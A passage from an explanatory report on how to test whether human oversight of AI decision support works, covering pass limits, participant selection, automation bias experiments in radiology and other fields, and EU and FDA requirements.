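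One overall margin is not enough, because it depends on how often the model is wrong in the test. Suppose the model is right on 90% of scans, and it raises the radiologists' accuracy by three points on those and lowers it by 20 points on the rest. The overall change is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20 = +0.7 points. If a new scanner later reduces the model's accuracy to 80%, the change becomes 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 20 = −1.6 points, even though the radiologists respond to the advice as before. A separate limit on how much accuracy radiologists lose when the model is wrong would have revealed this danger during the trial.

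Before the trial, the hospital might write down three requirements for radiologists and scans like its own. After three months of use, the radiologists must be no more than two points less accurate with the model than without it. On scans where the model is wrong, their accuracy must fall by no more than ten points. When the model is unavailable, their accuracy must be within three points of that of colleagues who never had it.

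The people responsible for the patients should choose the numbers two, ten and three, because these set how much harm the hospital will accept for how much benefit. No statistical method can supply them. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a good reason to set a stricter limit for missed tumours than for unnecessary follow-ups.

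### What participants need to know

A trial can show that people decide worse with a model without showing that anyone reasoned badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that a study cannot show flawed human decisions unless its participants had enough information to identify the best answer. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain may have decided well even if the day stays dry. A fair test compares each decision with what a perfectly rational person would have done with the same information. For that comparison to make sense, participants must know what they can choose, what might be true and how the researchers will score them. They also need some idea of how common each possibility is and how the advice relates to it.

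Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary study in which people use a model that predicts flight delays to decide which flights to book. Participants learn that the model is 80% accurate and see its "confidence" in each prediction, but nobody tells them how common delays are or whether the confidence figure takes the prediction itself into account. One group also sees explanations and follows wrong advice more often, so the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance. But even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out from this information when to follow the advice.

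Scoring causes a similar problem in medicine. If a missed tumour counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the best policy is to flag any scan with more than about a 9% chance of a tumour. A radiologist told only to "be as accurate as possible" will sensibly use a threshold of 50%, and in the analysis this will look like a bias towards missing tumours.

Studies often fall short of this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them the task had a right answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of these gave participants enough information, and three of those did so in only some conditions.

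Experts bring their own knowledge, so they may not need a briefing on how common tumours are. Hullman and colleagues argue that without one, the study also tests whether the experts' expectations match the researchers' choice of cases. They propose recording people's own predictions before showing the advice and counting those predictions as part of the available information. A harder problem is that a full briefing could make the test less realistic, because real users often don't know how accurate their model is on the patients in front of them.

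What a test must show depends largely on what the tester wants to claim. Hullman and colleagues accept that a well-designed randomised experiment can show that AI changed people's decisions even if participants had little information. A hospital can therefore establish that AI made its staff's decisions worse under the imperfect conditions in which they work. To blame the loss on automation bias or on the radiologists, it must also show that the radiologists had enough information to decide better.

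### When the right answer is hidden or disputed

Sometimes a right answer exists, but the decision prevents anyone from observing it. If a judge requires bail and the person stays in jail, nobody learns whether they would have committed a crime if released without bail. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also arises when a radiologist clears a scan, because the patient will probably not have a biopsy.

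Random assignment solves part of the problem, as Ben-Michael and colleagues show. Suppose arrested people are randomly assigned to two groups of 1,000, and the judge sees the advice for only one group. About the same number in each group would stay out of trouble if released, although nobody knows that number. If the judge releases 700 people who stay out of trouble with the advice and 680 without it, the advice has spared about 20 people unnecessary bail. Researchers can also see which releases went wrong in both groups, so they can calculate how much the advice changed the error rate without knowing the error rate itself. This works only if the advice affects people's later behaviour solely through the judge's decision. The calculation fails if, for example, the judge tells someone their risk score and this changes how they behave.

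In other tasks, people disagree about what the right answer is. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses software that selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider regards a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. The software picks four of ten men and three of ten women, a ratio of 75%. The provider would therefore regard the selection as unfair, but the employer may look at the candidates and find it fair. European discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that court decisions have no standard of correctness outside the legal procedure itself.

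A test can still measure influence in such cases. If benefits officers grant 60% of claims without the advice and 45% of comparable claims with it, the model has changed their decisions, but the difference does not show whether those decisions are better or worse. One way to find out is to have a panel of experienced officers judge the same claims without the model, and to report how often the panel members disagree with each other. Another is to test a part of the task that does have a right answer. For example, if the advice relies on an income figure that contradicts the payslip in the file, an officer who repeats the figure has made a mistake, even if the final award is reasonable.

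### What rules and guidelines ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses credit. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals or public agencies, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own symptoms is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

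These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Medical devices belong to the second group, according to Legal 500's guide for businesses, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Older advice may give the previous date. For example, *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for hospitals, gives August 2026, which was still correct when it appeared in June. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

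A duty to provide oversight is much easier to meet than a duty to show that it works. A hospital could appoint a trained radiologist with full authority to overrule the software, and that radiologist could still follow every wrong mark. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the awareness requirement as a duty to issue a notice. A notice would probably achieve little, since the word "Verify" on every instruction made no difference in Skitka's experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, providers must also check whether their measures work. This reading is reasonable, but the article prescribes no test or pass mark. It also names only overreliance, which could encourage providers to make users doubt good advice.

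Proving a failure afterwards would be hard. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single bad decision rarely shows automation bias, and that re-running the work as an experiment would probably cost too much, so courts would have to rely on expert witnesses. A trial before deployment, with a comparison group and a written pass mark, would give those witnesses better evidence.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. An organisation can check some of this on paper, such as whether a radiologist may overrule the software, but it has to test whether the radiologist can tell when to do so. The paper also reports a call for evidence that people can oversee such systems,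 to be provided before oversight becomes compulsory.

The US Food and Drug Administration comes closer to asking for that evidence. Its guidance on computer-assisted detection in radiology, revised in 2022, describes reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a set of images with and without the software. Such a study can show whether clinicians read worse with the software, although a good average may hide losses on the images where the software was wrong. In the test described in the agency's 2016 guidance on human factors, at least 15 people from each distinct group of users carry out the critical tasks under realistic conditions, and the developer investigates the errors that could cause serious harm. This can show that radiologists understand the software's marks and know how to dismiss them, but without a comparison group it cannot show whether the marks make them read worse. Both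 documents are non-binding recommendations.

DECIDE-AI, which Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published in 2022, is a reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI decision support. Researchers who follow it describe who the users were and how they trained, how often they agreed with the system, when they changed their minds because of it, and how their performance changed with practice. Readers need these details to judge whether human input remained sound, but the guideline sets no minimum result, so a study could follow every item and report that the users got worse.

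## Choosing participants who represent the real users

A test result applies only to people like those who took the test. If a hospital limits how much accuracy its radiologists may lose when the model is wrong, a trial with psychology students cannot show whether they stay within that limit. Much of the research has this weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. In 20 of them, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. Nearly half of the 22 used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

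### What has to match

Participants need to resemble the real users in whatever affects how people treat advice. Participants who match a hospital's staff in age and sex can still use a model differently from the staff.

| What has to match | How a mismatch can distort the result |
|---|---|
| Skill at the task | People who cannot judge the case themselves have little reason to resist the advice |
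| Experience with AI | Newcomers may distrust the model or expect too much of it |
| Training | Participants who know the system's typical errors may catch more of them than users will |
| Incentives | Someone who earns a fixed sum per case gains by accepting the advice quickly |
| Workload | A radiologist with an empty queue has more time to check |
| Responsibility | Nobody in an experiment has to explain a missed tumour to a patient |

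Recruiting real radiologists is not enough, because incentives, workload and responsibility depend on the situation. A radiologist who reads test scans at home on a Sunday doesn't face the interruptions or the risk to patients that they would at work. The effect of incentives is also hard to predict. In a study by Beck and colleagues, a bonus made no consistent difference when people checked emissions figures, but in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants sought AI advice less often and answered more accurately when the researchers rewarded accuracy. The safest course is to copy the pressures of the real job, including the number of cases people have to get through in an hour.

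Researchers often measure skill by asking people how good they are. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) calls 115 of its 455 online participants "experts" because they rated their own financial skills highest. Some of them may just be confident. It is better to measure skill by having participants judge a short set of cases with known answers, without the model.

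### Setting quotas and counting refusals

The tester should start with who makes the decisions, which may not match the makeup of the staff. Suppose a hospital employs 30 senior radiologists and 20 trainees, but the trainees read 70% of the scans because they cover the nights. A sample in proportion to the staff would be only 40% trainees and would give too much weight to the seniors.

A chatbot for the public has no staff list from which to draw participants, and its users include people who misread instructions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention* started with 600 recruits and excluded about a quarter of them with checks for bots, inattention and poor comprehension. Those checks make sense in an experiment about how people respond to a particular kind of advice, but a public service cannot turn away users who misunderstand the screen. Its testers should remove bots but report results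 with and without the people who failed the other checks.

The next step is to list the traits likely to change how much people rely on the model, and to set a minimum number of participants for each important group. Six traits with two levels each would produce 64 groups, so it is more practical to set quotas for two or three traits and record the rest. The number of people with each combination of traits matters too. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) measured 20 people's expertise in data science and their willingness to hand such work to an AI. There were seven trusting experts, seven trusting novices and five sceptical novices, but only one sceptical expert, which is too few to show whether sceptical experts catch more errors.

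Quotas may give a small group more than its real share of the sample, so the analysis then has to weight the results by the real proportions. Suppose the hospital tests 30 seniors and 30 trainees. On scans where the model is wrong, the seniors' accuracy falls by 4 percentage points and the trainees' by 14. The simple average is 9 points, within a limit of 10. But the trainees read 70% of the scans, so if the model errs equally often for both groups, the loss in practice is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 14 = 11 points, and the system fails. On a night when only trainees are working, the loss is 14 points.

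Finally, the tester should report who refused to take part, because refusals can bias the results. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured whether AI speeds up software developers. The developers listed their tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. A growing number of developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said in a survey that they had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. METR concluded that its results probably understated the benefit of AI.

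METR studied speed rather than judgement, but any test that takes the model away may lose the people who depend on it most. If those people have also lost the most skill, the test will underestimate the loss. A hospital should therefore report how many people it invited from each group, how many refused or dropped out, and why. It can also compare those who refused with those who took part, using data it already has, such as how often they use the software.

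### Can the public stand in for the military?

Using members of the public in place of professionals is cheap, and researchers sometimes argue that it is justified. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong. Horowitz and Kahn considered the public a suitable substitute because they saw no reason to assume that the military personnel who identify aircraft would behave differently.

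Two years later, *What is Human in Judgment?*, by Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin, provided evidence on that point. It reports the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, and compares them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
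| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Classed as rejecting correct AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9% for the cadets comes from 20 of 516 trials, and the 9.0% for the public from 143 of 1,592. These totals match the number of easier rounds in which participants received AI advice, right or wrong. About half the rounds had right advice, so participants could not have followed wrong advice in them, and the real rates must be about twice as high. A second analysis, which used only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice accuracy, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, confirms this. It estimated the rates at 8.3% for the cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). The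 cadets were still misled less than half as often as the public, but the 3.9% figure understates their error rate by about half.

The last row of the table is harder to correct, because doubling its figures in the same way gives rejection rates of about 89% and 90%, which are not believable. Cadets who were right 77% of the time in practice would already have agreed with most of the correct advice, so in those cases they had nothing to reject. The figures apparently include everyone who kept their answer, even those who were right from the start. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets and civilians were about equally averse to algorithms, but these figures do not establish that.

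It is also unclear why the cadets were harder to mislead. During practice, the public did hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice. However, practice accuracy did not predict who followed wrong advice, and the gap between the groups remained after adjusting for it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the difference, but accept that they cannot prove it. The academy also selects its students, and cadets may take a military task more seriously.

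The two groups also responded differently to descriptions of the adviser. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when it was said to have "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still being tested. The description made almost no difference to the young civilians, so a developer who tried out such a label only on them would have dropped it as useless.

The comparison is limited because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had become widespread. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that most people still knew little about AI. This addresses the concern well for people's ability to recognise aircraft, but less well for their willingness to believe a machine. The cadets were also all at one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.

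The cadets were volunteers from a single course. The course is compulsory, so it includes students of every subject, but 293 of the 529 cadets invited did not complete the survey. If those 293 had followed wrong advice as often as the public, the rate for the whole group would have been roughly (236 × 8.3% + 293 × 18.2%) / 529, or 13.8%. The cadets would still have done better than the public, but by about 4 percentage points instead of 10.

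Cadets are also only a substitute for officers. They have not spent years working with a particular system, and a survey of about 12 minutes cannot reproduce the workload or responsibility of identifying real aircraft. The study gives good reason to doubt that civilians can stand in for soldiers, but does not provide an error rate for soldiers.

The nine-country survey is more useful for what it suggests about experience with AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The estimated chance that someone would change their answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. The figures include changes towards both right and wrong advice, so they measure willingness to follow the AI rather than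 automation bias. The estimate for the top of the index is also based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Still, a tester who sets quotas for AI experience should use at least three levels, because a yes-or-no split would group the people most inclined to follow the AI with those least inclined to.

### Differences that an average hides

Two groups can have similar average accuracy for opposite reasons. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians, 11 fully trained and 10 still in training, whether they would refer children for an autism evaluation. Each read four real case files, two of them with software that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. With the software, the trained clinicians were right 59% of the time and the trainees 55%, but the two groups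 differed more when the cases were split by whether the software was right.

| Correct decisions with the software | Training complete | Still in training |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion was right | 9 of 16 (56%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Suggestion was wrong | 4 of 6 (67%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |

The trainees seem to have depended on the software, while the trained clinicians did about as well whether it was right or wrong. Leroy and colleagues found that this difference was statistically significant, but the bottom row contains only ten decisions about two children. If training made no difference, all four correct answers would still come from the trained clinicians about one time in 14. One of the two files also mistakenly included a sentence stating that the child had autism. The result is a good reason to set separate quotas for trainees in a larger trial, but it can't reliably predict how often they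 will be misled.

However, experience does not always predict who will benefit from AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) asked 140 radiologists to estimate the probability of various findings on chest X-rays, from 0 to 100. They measured error as the distance between each estimate and a reference probability. AI reduced the average error by 0.47 points in the half of radiologists who benefited most and increased it by 0.36 points in the other half, so the average effect across both halves was close to zero. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

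Yu and colleagues found that radiologists' unaided skill did not predict how much they benefited from AI. They measured skill on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another. When they used the same cases for both, weaker radiologists falsely appeared to gain more because of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A radiologist who happened to do badly on the unaided scans looked weak, and the same bad score made any later improvement look large.

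Reviews that include less specialised readers report different results. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* reports that trainees, junior doctors and emergency physicians generally gained more from AI than experienced radiologists did. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found a similar pattern in several studies, although many had only one reader at a given level of experience. The results may differ because Yu and colleagues studied only radiologists, whose skill varied less. A hospital therefore has good reason to test trainees and specialists separately, but it should not leave out its most senior radiologists on the assumption that they are safe.

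### Crowd workers, students and scarce experts

Crowd workers cost much less than specialists. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) paid them $1.00 each, plus ten cents for every correct answer, and recruited 30 for each version of the experiment. Hiring 30 specialists for three hours at METR's original rate of $150 an hour would cost $13,500, and a hospital would also have to find someone to do their normal work.

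*Adjust for Trust* also recruited doctors through the same website, for $2.00 plus the same bonus, but found only 20 per version. Because some participants might have lied about their qualifications, the researchers discarded anyone whose unaided answers were close to chance. This removes impostors, but it can also remove real doctors who are poor at the task, whom a hospital would particularly want to test. Checking participants' professional registration instead would keep those doctors in the study.

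Crowd workers are cheap enough that researchers can compare many versions of a system. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) divided lay people playing blackjack into eight groups, which allowed comparisons of accurate and inaccurate models with and without explanations, but it had only two groups of experts in skin disease. The lay experiment could show that a feature can change how people use advice, but not how often a dermatologist would follow a wrong diagnosis.

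How well students represent the real users depends on what they study. Medical students and trainees may soon use the system at work, so they represent its beginners well but its senior users poorly. Psychology students who judge scans are in effect members of the public who are easy to recruit. Professionals from online panels are another compromise. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) recruited more than 500 managers, consultants and data analysts, mostly online, screened them for competence and let them practise with the model. Such participants can bring real skills to a trial, but they are not doing their own work for their own clients.

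We have no fixed rate for converting lay results into expert ones. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* found that wrong advice lowered accuracy by 17.2 points among non-experts in an art task and by 7.1 points among dermatology professionals, although both groups had started at about 51% on the cases concerned. The groups did different tasks, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from expertise.

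To find out whether a result from stand-in participants holds for real users, the tester has to give both groups the same cases and the same advice. Suppose an insurer wants staff to check figures that a model has extracted from invoices, a task that lay people can also do. With 400 crowd workers, a new screen reduces the share of wrong figures they accept from 40% to 25%. The insurer decides that the screen is worth adopting only if it prevents its claims handlers from accepting at least five in every hundred wrong figures. It then tests both screens with 60 handlers, who accept 15% of wrong figures with the old screen and 12% with the new one. The estimated effect is in the same direction, but a reduction of three per hundred is below the insurer's threshold. With only 60 handlers the estimate is uncertain, so the insurer should look at the confidence interval before rejecting the screen.

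Lay people cannot read mammograms, so a hospital cannot run this comparison for its main task. It can use crowd workers to find out whether people notice a warning or understand a percentage, and then test the diagnosis itself with its own radiologists. If it later gives the software to emergency doctors, it will need to test those doctors too.

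## Choosing the cases and the model's errors

Suppose a hospital tests radiologists by giving each of them 100 scans from an ordinary week. If one scan in 200 contains a tumour and the software misses 5% of tumours, it misses one in about every 4,000 scans, so nearly all the radiologists will finish without seeing a tumour that the software missed. The hospital would learn almost nothing about the error it fears most, so it has to choose the cases deliberately, and its choices can bias the result in either direction.

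### Cases with known answers

Nobody who has seen the model's advice should set the right answers, or the model will be scored partly against its own advice. For scans, the answers usually come from biopsies and follow-up. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, used 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and the healthy women had shown no sign of cancer for at least two more years.

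Some of the 50 cancer cases were mammograms that somebody had read as normal one or two years before screening found the cancer. A radiologist could see the tumour when looking at them again. Such cases are valuable because an archive of tumours found at the first reading leaves out those that radiologists tend to miss. But a tumour is much easier to see for someone who knows it is there. Evans and colleagues mention estimates of missed cancers that range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer knew about the later diagnosis. A second reviewer who does not know about the diagnosis should therefore confirm that the tumour is visible.

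Where no biopsy exists, a panel can decide. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied a diagnostic "copilot" for family doctors. Three practising doctors compared each diagnosis with the reference answer for the case, without knowing whether the doctor who made the diagnosis had seen the copilot's advice. They had written rules to accept synonyms, and to accept a broader category only if a family doctor could not have identified the exact subtype. They agreed closely, with a kappa of about 0.9 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a panel disagrees about a case, it is better to keep the case and report it separately, because dropping such cases makes the set easier than real work.

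### Easy cases, hard cases and rare ones

Cusacovich and colleagues used only hard cases because they wanted a stress test. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In 140 of these, chosen at random, an AI copilot listened and displayed possible diagnoses. After each consultation, the doctor could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, doctors included the right diagnosis 62.3% of the time without the copilot and 74.6% with it. Doctors can look things up at work but could not in the study, so the gain in practice may be smaller. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the copilot.

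The benefit varied greatly with the difficulty of the case.

| Difficulty of the case | Change in accuracy with the copilot |
|---|---|
| Hardest quarter | +43.9 points |
| Second quarter | +31.1 points |
| Third quarter | +0.6 points |
| Easiest quarter | −7.7 points |

Regression to the mean would produce some of the difference between easy and hard cases even if the copilot helped equally on both, because the researchers defined difficulty by how often doctors without the copilot got the case wrong in the same experiment, with only about three such consultations per case. A clinic where most patients are easy to diagnose could therefore be wrong to conclude that the copilot would do harm. Cusacovich and colleagues accept that these results can only suggest hypotheses. A tester can avoid the problem by having a separate group judge the cases unaided beforehand, then including easy, middling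 and hard cases in known proportions.

It is harder to reproduce the rarity of real cases in a test than their difficulty. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer. At that rate, a test with 50 cancers would need between 12,500 and 17,000 mammograms. Laboratory tests therefore use a much higher share of positive cases, often half, but people search differently when targets are rare and miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

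Evans and colleagues found a similar effect among specialists. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Nine months after that, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session of about three hours.

| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
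|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy scans called abnormal | 20% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance. The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, but people may concentrate harder when they know they are in a test. The researchers also cite laboratory work in which rarity did not affect how well radiologists told cancers from healthy scans, so rarity may mainly make people require more evidence before they call a scan suspicious.

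A hospital that uses a test set with many tumours should treat the miss rate it measures as a minimum. It should also keep the share of tumours the same with and without the software, or it will confuse the effect of the software with the effect of how common tumours are. Telling the radiologists how many scans contain tumours helps them choose a sensible threshold, but if they learn that half do, they will behave even less as they do at work.

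Some systems change the mix of scans that people read by clearing some without human review. This may matter less than it seems, because removing half of the scans would only raise the share with disease from about 0.4% to 0.8%, as Jeremy Wolfe pointed out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

### Real errors and invented ones

A tester can show people mistakes that the model made, or seed errors by deliberately attaching wrong advice to cases. Sánchez thinks an experiment with seeded errors gives the clearest estimate of automation bias among clinicians. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each one to a standard category for how suspicious it looked. The category suggested to them was right for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

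| Radiologists | Right category when the advice was right | Right category when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment showed that even very experienced radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice. It is less useful for estimating what happens in a clinic. As Sánchez points out, no real model produced the advice, no patient was at risk, and 30% of suggestions were wrong, far more than with systems in use. The figures also compare one set of mammograms with another, rather than the same mammograms read with and without advice. If the 12 mammograms with wrong advice were harder than the rest, part of the gap would have appeared even without advice.

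Later experiments included unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. The false marks included harmless features that a novice could easily take for an aneurysm, such as an artery that splits and rejoins.

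*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real mistakes made by commercial software. Ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with the software's marks. The researchers chose a set in which the software had missed 14 cancers and marked 14 healthy mammograms. On the missed cancers, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on points in these images slightly less often.

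With the software, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy mammograms that it had falsely marked, up from 21% unaided. Each mark came with a score from 10 to 100 for how suspicious the area was, and low scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy mammogram with three marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall without AI, and two did with it. Practice could also have helped, because every reader worked unaided first. A test needs separate quotas for missed tumours and false marks, rather than a single quota for "wrong advice", because the two errors can affect the same readers in opposite ways.

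The 21% means that the healthy mammograms the software got wrong also misled experienced readers about four times in five, before the readers had seen any of its marks. Real errors cluster on particular cases, such as blurred images and unusual anatomy, and many of these are hard for people as well. Seeded errors usually do not follow this pattern. A tester might attach "no tumour" to a scan with an obvious tumour, which is an error the software would never make. If radiologists catch it, the test will overstate how well they catch real errors, and if they follow it, the test will exaggerate the danger.

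Seeded errors can also look strange in other ways. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study that used manipulated AI output. Explanations, including heatmaps of the areas behind the AI's answer, cut automation bias among junior radiologists from 41.7% to 20.0%. This large improvement would carry over to practice only if explanations of genuine mistakes look as odd as explanations of seeded ones.

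The copilot study shows how to separate the effect of a real error from the difficulty of the case, because the copilot also produced suggestions in consultations where doctors could not see them. When its main suggestion was wrong and visible, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) when it was wrong and hidden. Without the hidden suggestions, the whole 57% would have looked like overreliance. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +36.8), so the effect of seeing the wrong suggestion is itself uncertain.

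The choice of errors can determine a study's main finding. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* found that readers were better at telling 75 mammograms with cancer from 75 without when they had AI support. Taib and colleagues found a large loss in performance on a set in which the software was wrong in 28 of 60 cases. Both results can be true, since the first is an average over many cases and the second shows what happens when the software fails.

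Real errors are better for most purposes. The hospital can run the software over several years of old scans with known outcomes and draw a random sample of its mistakes. Seeded errors are still useful for dangerous mistakes that are too rare to collect in large enough numbers, if the tester models them on the few real examples and analyses them separately. Designing questions so that the AI is wrong is a more extreme version of the same method. A new version of the software will make different mistakes, so the hospital has to run it over the old scans again before reusing the test.

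### Why people miss rare errors

Even a random sample of a model's real mistakes does not reproduce how rarely they occur, and people tend to monitor a system less closely when it is rarely wrong.

The classic experiments on this point varied whether the automation's reliability stayed constant. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while software watched four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten minutes, and participants had to catch any that the software missed. The software always caught 14 of the 16 for some participants and nine for others. For the rest, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

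After the first ten minutes, people with the changeable software caught significantly more of the faults their software missed than people with steady software did. Their detection rate passed 80% after about 40 minutes, while the rate for people with steady software stayed low. Surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether the steady software caught 14 faults or nine. People seem to have settled into a habit because the software performed predictably, even when it performed poorly. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning. Those who had worked with steady software then improved, but still did worse than those who had worked with the changeable software.

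The published version, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), covers 40 people in two experiments. It adds that when watching the gauges was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's error rate was steady. A trial in which radiologists do nothing but read scans in a quiet room may therefore miss complacency that they would show at work. The results suggest including normal interruptions, keeping the error rate steady, and running each session for well over 20 minutes.

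Even the better software in these experiments missed two faults every ten minutes, so its misses were not rare. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) used only one failure in a 30-minute session. In two of its three versions of the task, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

The first failure after a long run of good advice should be measured separately. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) studied such failures in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* and separated wrong advice from missing advice. Each participant can experience a first failure only once, so the tester needs more participants rather than more cases. If 40% of 60 radiologists catch the first error, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 52%. Different radiologists should see different errors first, or the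 result will depend mostly on one scan. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to establish trust, although ten is a short run compared with months of use.

Once people have noticed one error, they may search differently for the next. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. They added 50 displays with feedback on the students' answers. Half of these contained a T for some students, and all of them did for the others. Both groups found more of the rare Ts in the other displays. In a second experiment the target could be a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the added displays contained it. The extra targets apparently helped by making that letter seem more common.

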